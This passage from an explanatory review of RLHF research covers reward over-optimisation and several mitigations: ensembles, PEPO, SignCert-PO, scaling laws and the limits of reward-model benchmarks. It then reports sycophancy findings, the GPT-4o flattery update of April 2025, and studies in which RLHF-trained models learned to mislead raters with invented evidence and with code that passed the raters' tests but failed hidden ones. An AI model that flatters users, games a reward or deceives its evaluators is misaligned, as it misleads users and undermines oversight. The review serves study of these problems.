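The last term adds b·d·log k to the gain, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds could raise the peak gain fourfold and 100 rounds a hundredfold, so it must fail at some point. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the rounds became too short. Under the formula, extra rounds also don't reduce the losses from random error, which are part of a. Each round requires new labelling and training.

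### Ensembles and pessimism

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, and disagreement between them suggests that the scores may be unreliable. The policy might receive the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods are pessimistic, meaning they judge an uncertain answer by a cautious estimate of its reward. If answer A scores slightly higher than answer B but its score is much less certain, a pessimistic method chooses B.

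Ensembles of reward models need more computation, and they fail when all the models share a mistake. Later work found that policies could still exploit misleading features that every model scored highly (cited in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026). Training several reward models on similar labels makes such shared mistakes likely.

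Barla and colleagues applied the idea to DPO without training reward models. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into groups and trains a lightweight version of the policy on each. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest probability that any version assigns, after a correction for the prompt, and then rescales these minimums to add up to 100%. Suppose one version gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and another gives them 50%, 5% and 45%. Without the correction, the minimums are 50%, 5% and 10%, which rescale to 77%, 8% and 15%. PEPO therefore favours A, on which the versions agree, over B and C, on which they disagree.

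Other pessimistic forms of DPO already had guarantees that depended only on coverage of the good policy, but developers had to know the distribution behind the dataset's answers or have a known policy close to it. This is often impossible. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO does not need this information. PEPO's shortfall against a good policy shrinks roughly like √(C/N), where C is that policy's coverage coefficient and N is the number of preference pairs.

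The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a tabular setting, in which there are finitely many prompts and answers and the policy can learn about each one separately. The full bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of prompts, in proportion to the number of possible answers, and exponentially with the range of the reward. There are so many possible texts that the bound gives no useful figure for a language model. For Barla and colleagues, the most important open problem is extending the result beyond the tabular setting.

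In the experiments, PEPO's win rate rose and then stayed stable. PEPO used three versions of Llama and two of each 7-billion-parameter model. At their best epochs, the Llama policies beat the starting model in 76.1% of comparisons under PEPO, 70.7% under χ²PO and 69.7% under DPO with added supervised fine-tuning. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Splitting the data among more versions made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each version had fewer pairs to learn from.

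PEPO also has to run several models when generating text, which makes it slower than DPO. It produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so a developer cannot simply continue training from it. Barla and colleagues recommend using it as the last step in a pipeline.

### Discounting rewards that could easily change sign

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and change how the policy learns from it. In their setup, the policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that turns a bad answer's advantage positive makes the policy more likely to repeat that answer.

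Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how small a change to the reward model would reverse each sign. It considers changes only to the reward model's last layer, which calculates the score from a list of numbers representing the answer, called its features. The smallest change that could reverse the sign of an advantage A is:

Δ = |A| / (distance of the answer's features from the group average)

Training then multiplies the advantage by a weight, 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose an answer's features are 10 units from the average and ε is 0.02. If the answer's advantage is 0.5, Δ is 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the weight is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6, so training uses an advantage of 0.3. If its advantage is only 0.1, Δ is 0.01 and the weight is −1, so training lowers the answer's probability even though the reward model scored it above average.

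Ono and colleagues tested the method with a gold model on summarising Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table gives each policy's win rate, as a percentage, against human-written reference answers. The ensemble consists of three smaller reward models. BSPO is designed to keep the policy within the behaviour supported by its data, and AdvPO uses a pessimistic reward calculated with the reward model's training data.

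| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
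| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary reinforcement learning made both policies worse. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, though its lead was sometimes small. The exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, where BSPO did much better than SignCert-PO and ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better. Many of the results for competing methods come from a single run, so small differences are not reliable.

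SignCert-PO added almost no training time. It helped most when the reward model had learned from relatively few preference pairs. It still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty was very small, the gold score collapsed under both SignCert-PO and ordinary training. In the comparison on summaries, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have prevented the collapse, but SignCert-PO still finished with a higher gold score.

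For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest win rate according to the gold model. Real projects have no gold model, and choosing settings with the proxy could bring over-optimisation back. SignCert-PO also depends on the assumption that reversed signs cause much of the harm. The experiments support this, since the proxy and gold models gave opposite signs less often under SignCert-PO than under ordinary training. But an error in the size of a reward can also do damage, for instance by shifting the group average and reversing the signs of other answers.

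### The 2022 laws on newer models and real people

Gao and colleagues found clear patterns as they varied the size of the reward model, but not as they varied the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, return to that question with newer models. Their theory treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in quality cannot exceed:

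σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here p is the chance that a possible answer suits a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the most the data can do is identify the best of those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. The KL limit also restricts how selectively the policy can choose. The lower of these two limits sets the bound, so the permitted KL divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

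With σ and p both at 1 and no tight limit on K, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the bound by only about 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2. If K is 3, the bound is 2.4 for both values of M.

To test this prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3-based proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-n to up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest gain in gold score for each amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A curve based on log M fitted nearly as well (99.0%), while a curve based on √M (80.3%) and a straight line (57.1%) fitted less well.

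These results show strongly diminishing returns but only weakly favour √(log M) over log M. √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies, while log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy trained on noisy labels. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so larger datasets also contained more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. This makes it hard to separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

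The study examined how high the peak is but not how quickly quality falls after it, so it supports only part of the 2022 account. Instead of training a policy, Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning. They leave tests with human preferences and with policy training for future work.

These experiments fitted the laws to the judgements of models instead of collecting new ones from people. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used gold reward models, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. Comparing a proxy with a gold model can show where the two differ, but not where the gold model differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this second source of over-optimisation but left it out of their experiment. It matters in practice, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a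 GPT-4o update that had become flattering despite good results in its usual tests.

In a direct test, people would compare answers from many points in a training run, including points well past the apparent peak. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 comparisons. Testing ten points from each of five runs would take 125,000 comparisons, and the annotators could still miss the same faults as the people who labelled the training data.

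## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers with several candidate reward models want to pick the best one before paying for a training run, so they usually compare the models' accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Very low accuracy is a bad sign, but above a moderate level, more accurate reward models have often produced policies that were no better, and sometimes worse.

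*RewardBench* (2024) turned this test into a public leaderboard, with pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) later reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Researchers call the underlying problem objective mismatch. The reward model learns to predict labels, the policy learns to raise the reward model's score, and the developer wants useful answers. Predicting labels well guarantees neither a higher score nor useful answers. Accuracy can mislead even when every label is right, because the test pairs usually come from other models and may not resemble what the policy writes. Accuracy also treats all wrong orderings as equally bad and ignores the size of the gap between the two scores.

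### Why the size of the gap matters

Suppose two reward models both score answer A above answer B, one by 1 point and the other by 0.01. They are equally accurate on this pair. If the starting model gives both answers the same probability and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 0.1, the best policy under that penalty has odds of exp(gap/β) to 1 in favour of A, where the gap is the difference in scores. A 1-point gap gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so the policy picks A more than 99.99% of the time, while a 0.01-point gap gives odds of 1.105 to 1, so it picks A 52.5% of the time.

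If every gap between rewards were 100 times too small, the developer could divide β by 100. That doesn't work when a reward model scores some answers far apart and others almost the same, because a smaller β also magnifies the effect of the gaps that were already large.

The size of the gaps also affects how fast the policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score for that prompt, calculated over the answers the policy tends to write. In the example, the variance is 0.25 with the larger gap and 0.000025 with the smaller one.

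They proved that the time reinforcement learning needs to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to 1 / (variance)^(1/3). Cutting the variance 10,000-fold, as in the example, multiplies this minimum time by about 22. The same limit applies to the time needed to improve true quality. Training adjusts the policy according to how far each answer's score is from the average, so the adjustments are tiny when the scores are close together.

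Razin and colleagues also proved that training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate model scores one good answer far above all the others. A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ from one starting policy to another, because the variance of the rewards depends on which answers the policy writes. The last two results assume a simplified policy that learns about each answer separately. All three are about the speed of training, so they don't show which policy would be best after a very long run.

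Best-of-n is different because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the n answers, however small the gaps between their scores.

### Reward variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy data and pairs from a public dataset, and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variances below are comparable.

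| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on on-policy pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on public pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold standard with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with smaller gaps raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one learned reward model even did better than the gold standard. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

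After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of answer. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

High reward variance does not help if the rewards are inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest variance for every starting policy. Policies trained against it gained the most on the reward they were trained to maximise, but their gold scores did not rise to match.

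### RewardBench 2 and the model's lineage

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to the first benchmark, and compared its scores with results from both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Using new questions avoids overlap with the benchmarks used to test policies, which could inflate the correlation between reward model scores and policy scores.

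In five of the areas, the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth area also tests the size of the gaps between scores. For a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow", all the right answers should score above all the wrong ones, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the right answers. Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one.

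The benchmark predicted best-of-n performance well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from a fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers across seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual questions.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu model with 17 of the reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies. But those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version, if they came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts.

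When either condition failed, results dropped sharply. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, often failed to improve the Tülu policy at all. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu policy come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not test more distant pairings, such as Llama with Qwen, because they used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

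They did not establish why lineage matters. One clue is that reward models ranked answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Errors that do no harm

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to make accuracy a better predictor of the trained language model's quality by ignoring the reward model's mistakes that do not matter. An error on an answer that the policy almost never produces has little effect. A wrong score for a poor answer also usually doesn't matter if the score is below the policy's average, because training will still make that answer less likely.

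Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose the best answer deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre answer than the best one, training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves the policy directly towards the best one.

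Shang and colleagues' "harm-aware" accuracy does not count a wrong ordering as an error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For example, if the average is 2, the rejected answer scores 1 and the chosen answer scores 0.5, the ordering is an error only under ordinary accuracy.

In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models suit individual users, claims that its scores track results from both best-of-n and reinforcement learning much more closely than other benchmarks' scores do, but its questions cover a narrower kind of preference.

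### Reward models that reason first

A generative reward model, or judge, writes its verdict as text instead of producing a score, and it can reason about the answers first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason first against judges that give only a verdict. They trained Qwen3 judges of five sizes to imitate a larger gold judge, which had learned from Reddit votes on short stories. They then used the trained judges to train story-writing policies with DPO on fresh pairs of answers.

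The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight comparisons, the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Their average lead was 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67% on the usual rating scale. The confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight comparisons. Accuracy also didn't predict which stage of a judge's training would produce the best policy. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than it did later in its training, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

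The two kinds of judge also went through different training, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. It is also unclear whether people would prefer the winning stories. A different Qwen3 judge compared the best outputs in two of the eight settings and chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the supposedly better policy began with the same line.

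Raychev and colleagues found a clear advantage for verdict-only judges at 1.7 billion parameters, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite with Qwen3 judges of that size. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and declined less afterwards. The gold judges may explain part of the disagreement, because in each study the judges that produced better policies worked in the same way as the gold judge. Raychev's gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, while the other study used gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model.

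Developers can also check the reasons a judge gives. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reasoning judges that had almost identical accuracy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though its reward kept rising. The judges differed in their stated reasons. In one example from the paper, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a judge correctly picks the better reply, but for its bullet points rather than its sympathy.

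The table gives each judge's accuracy and the percentage of its correct verdicts that it reached for the wrong reasons. RewardBench 2 scores are higher here because Lai and colleagues split its questions into pairs.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
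| PPE | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Across the judges Lai and colleagues tested, accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38), while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reasons correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). This is by far the best result for any offline measure in these studies, but it rests on about seven judges, two of which they had trained to give the right reasons. Among four judges in the middle of the range, with scores of 39.5 to 44.5 on HelpSteer3, higher scores did not consistently go with better policies. The measure also depends on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and checked whether the judges' reasons matched them.

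### What a developer can learn before training

A developer can rule out some bad reward models with little compute. Accuracy on the policy's own answers is more informative than accuracy on a public benchmark, and if the reward model gives those answers nearly the same score, training may be slow. The developer can also check whether the reward model shares the policy's base model and training prompts.

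Size helps somewhat in choosing among the remaining candidates. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the largest of several reward models, with 72 billion parameters, trained the policy with the best chat results, while the policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter model tended to raise its scores by making answers longer. Higher RewardBench scores did not reliably bring better chat results. Raychev and colleagues also found that larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the policy, although their 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

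Of the remaining tests, best-of-n takes the least compute, because the developer can sample one set of answers and reuse it for every reward model. But it only covers answers that the starting model already writes, and reinforcement learning usually leads the model to write very different ones. A reward model can therefore do well on this test and still give too high a score to answers that appear only later in training.

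A short trial run reaches some of those answers, but the ranking of reward models can change with the length of the run. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version. The policy's size also affected when it peaked. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A stopping point chosen from a trial on a smaller policy could therefore be far too late for the full-size one.

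## Why does training on approval produce flattery and convincing errors?

RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, and people approve of bad answers for two reasons. They may like being agreed with, so training encourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. They may also want the right answer but lack the time or knowledge to notice a mistake, in which case training encourages mistakes that are hard to notice. These problems need different remedies. Expert raters can help with the second by catching errors that other people miss, but they may like flattery as much as other people do.

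### Do raters prefer answers that agree with them?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human feedback could be responsible for flattery, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's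 beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

Users are often right, so a preference for agreement is not always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an LLM judge to assess whether the user's claim was valid, then score how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable. Community Alignment is a dataset designed to capture diverse values, made up of choices by annotators in five countries.

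| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits the HH-RLHF data better than the Arena data, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals and relationships. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they may care more about being told they are right. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, and the study did not isolate the effect of the rater's role.

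### What optimisation does to a weak preference

Reward models can turn a slight pattern in the labels into a strong one, as they did with length and lists. For sycophancy, the evidence from 2023 is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used the reward model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers made the chosen one less likely to adopt a user's wrong guess or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards their tastes. It was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed.

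The reward model could pick less sycophantic answers. It did so consistently when Sharma and colleagues preceded each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational, because that evidence doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm. A controlled experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes closer to separating them, although its rewards came from an LLM judge instead of people. They trained Llama 3.2 3B many times with the same algorithm and changed only the judge's rubric, a written list of grading criteria. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite.

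Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values they expected to encourage sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap had widened with further optimisation, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 points at step 500. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

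### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model came from a different kind of feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one conversation that Lambert reproduces, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful".

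OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, safety, helpfulness and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

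Giving user approval more weight can make a flattering reply outscore an honest one. Suppose the honest reply scores 2 on the main signal and 1 on user approval, while the flattering one scores 1 and 3. If user approval has a weight of 0.25, the honest reply wins by 2.25 to 1.75. If the weight rises to 0.75, the flattering reply wins by 3.25 to 2.75, even though the individual scores are the same. OpenAI has not published the actual weights. Lambert suspects that reinforcement learning favours whichever objective is easiest to raise, which would make the balance between signals even harder to control.

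OpenAI's checks did not stop the launch. Its offline tests generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the model based on the favourable results despite the testers' unease.

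The A/B test could hardly have served as an independent check on the new reward signal, because both recorded whether users liked the answers. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had also promised to change training to steer the model away from sycophancy.

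The episode shows that user approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, but we can't tell exactly how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison that removes them one at a time.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though none from the second half of 2026. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get the models to agree with users who had particular personalities and histories. When the models had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. The average rate was 34.2% when the message suggested that the user was unwilling to hear disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

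Many assistants now store information about their users and add it to the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

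These rates don't show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use, because the profiles were synthetic and every message was a provocation. Other tests give quite different figures. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which models from seven families accepted a user's mistaken answer 63.7% of the time on average. The wide range between models is more informative than any single rate because it suggests that this kind of sycophancy depends on how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable result of human feedback.

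### Does a warmer model make more mistakes?

Developers often want a friendly model, but a friendlier model might also be more deferential. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations to sound warmer, while aiming to keep the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten answers.

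The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase across tasks and models was 7.4. The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness.

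Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the original models on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, as were the agreeable answers in Lamparth and colleagues' data, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. Three models trained on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the original models or better, so fine-tuning in general was probably not the cause, although the warm and cold answers may have differed in more than warmth.

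The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no preference pairs, reward model or reinforcement learning. It shows that teaching a model a warm manner can make it less accurate and more deferential, but not that human raters cause this or that RLHF would have the same effect. Raters would also have to reward warmth, and the ratings of friendly and direct chatbots in *Mind the Style* gave no clear evidence that they do. RLHF could also differ from imitation, because a reward model that penalised mistakes might preserve accuracy while the tone became warmer. To test this, researchers would need to reward warmth with and without a separate reward for accuracy and compare the resulting models.

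### Errors that raters accept

Raters can approve a false answer even when they have no wish to be flattered. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and asked crowdworkers to choose between an answer that agreed and one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, so the test measured whether they could recognise the truth more than whether they enjoyed agreement. They could not look anything up, and although they usually chose the correct answer, they did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. On the hardest ones, Claude 2's reward model scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

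The false answers in that study came from a model instructed to be sycophantic. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would learn to mislead people without such an instruction. They used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

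For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because people in a pilot study had tended to write only a couple of simple tests.

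They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
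|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The raters were not careless, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds against 540).

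The trained reading models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One program passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the version the model wrote before RLHF failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

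### Was the training set-up realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading models had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, the remaining text was not enough to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it against the passage.

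Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning therefore also mattered.

For programming, the critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. That version also includes a reply from Wen's side, who argue that cutting long inputs is common in RLHF software, and that hiding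 the passage from the reward model imitates human raters who have no time to check a long source.

The criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people by default. When a model can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, being right may be the easiest way to earn reward. But the original experiment shows what can happen when neither condition holds, which becomes more likely as tasks get harder to check. The rerun covered only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it could not show whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

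### What could help raters and developers?

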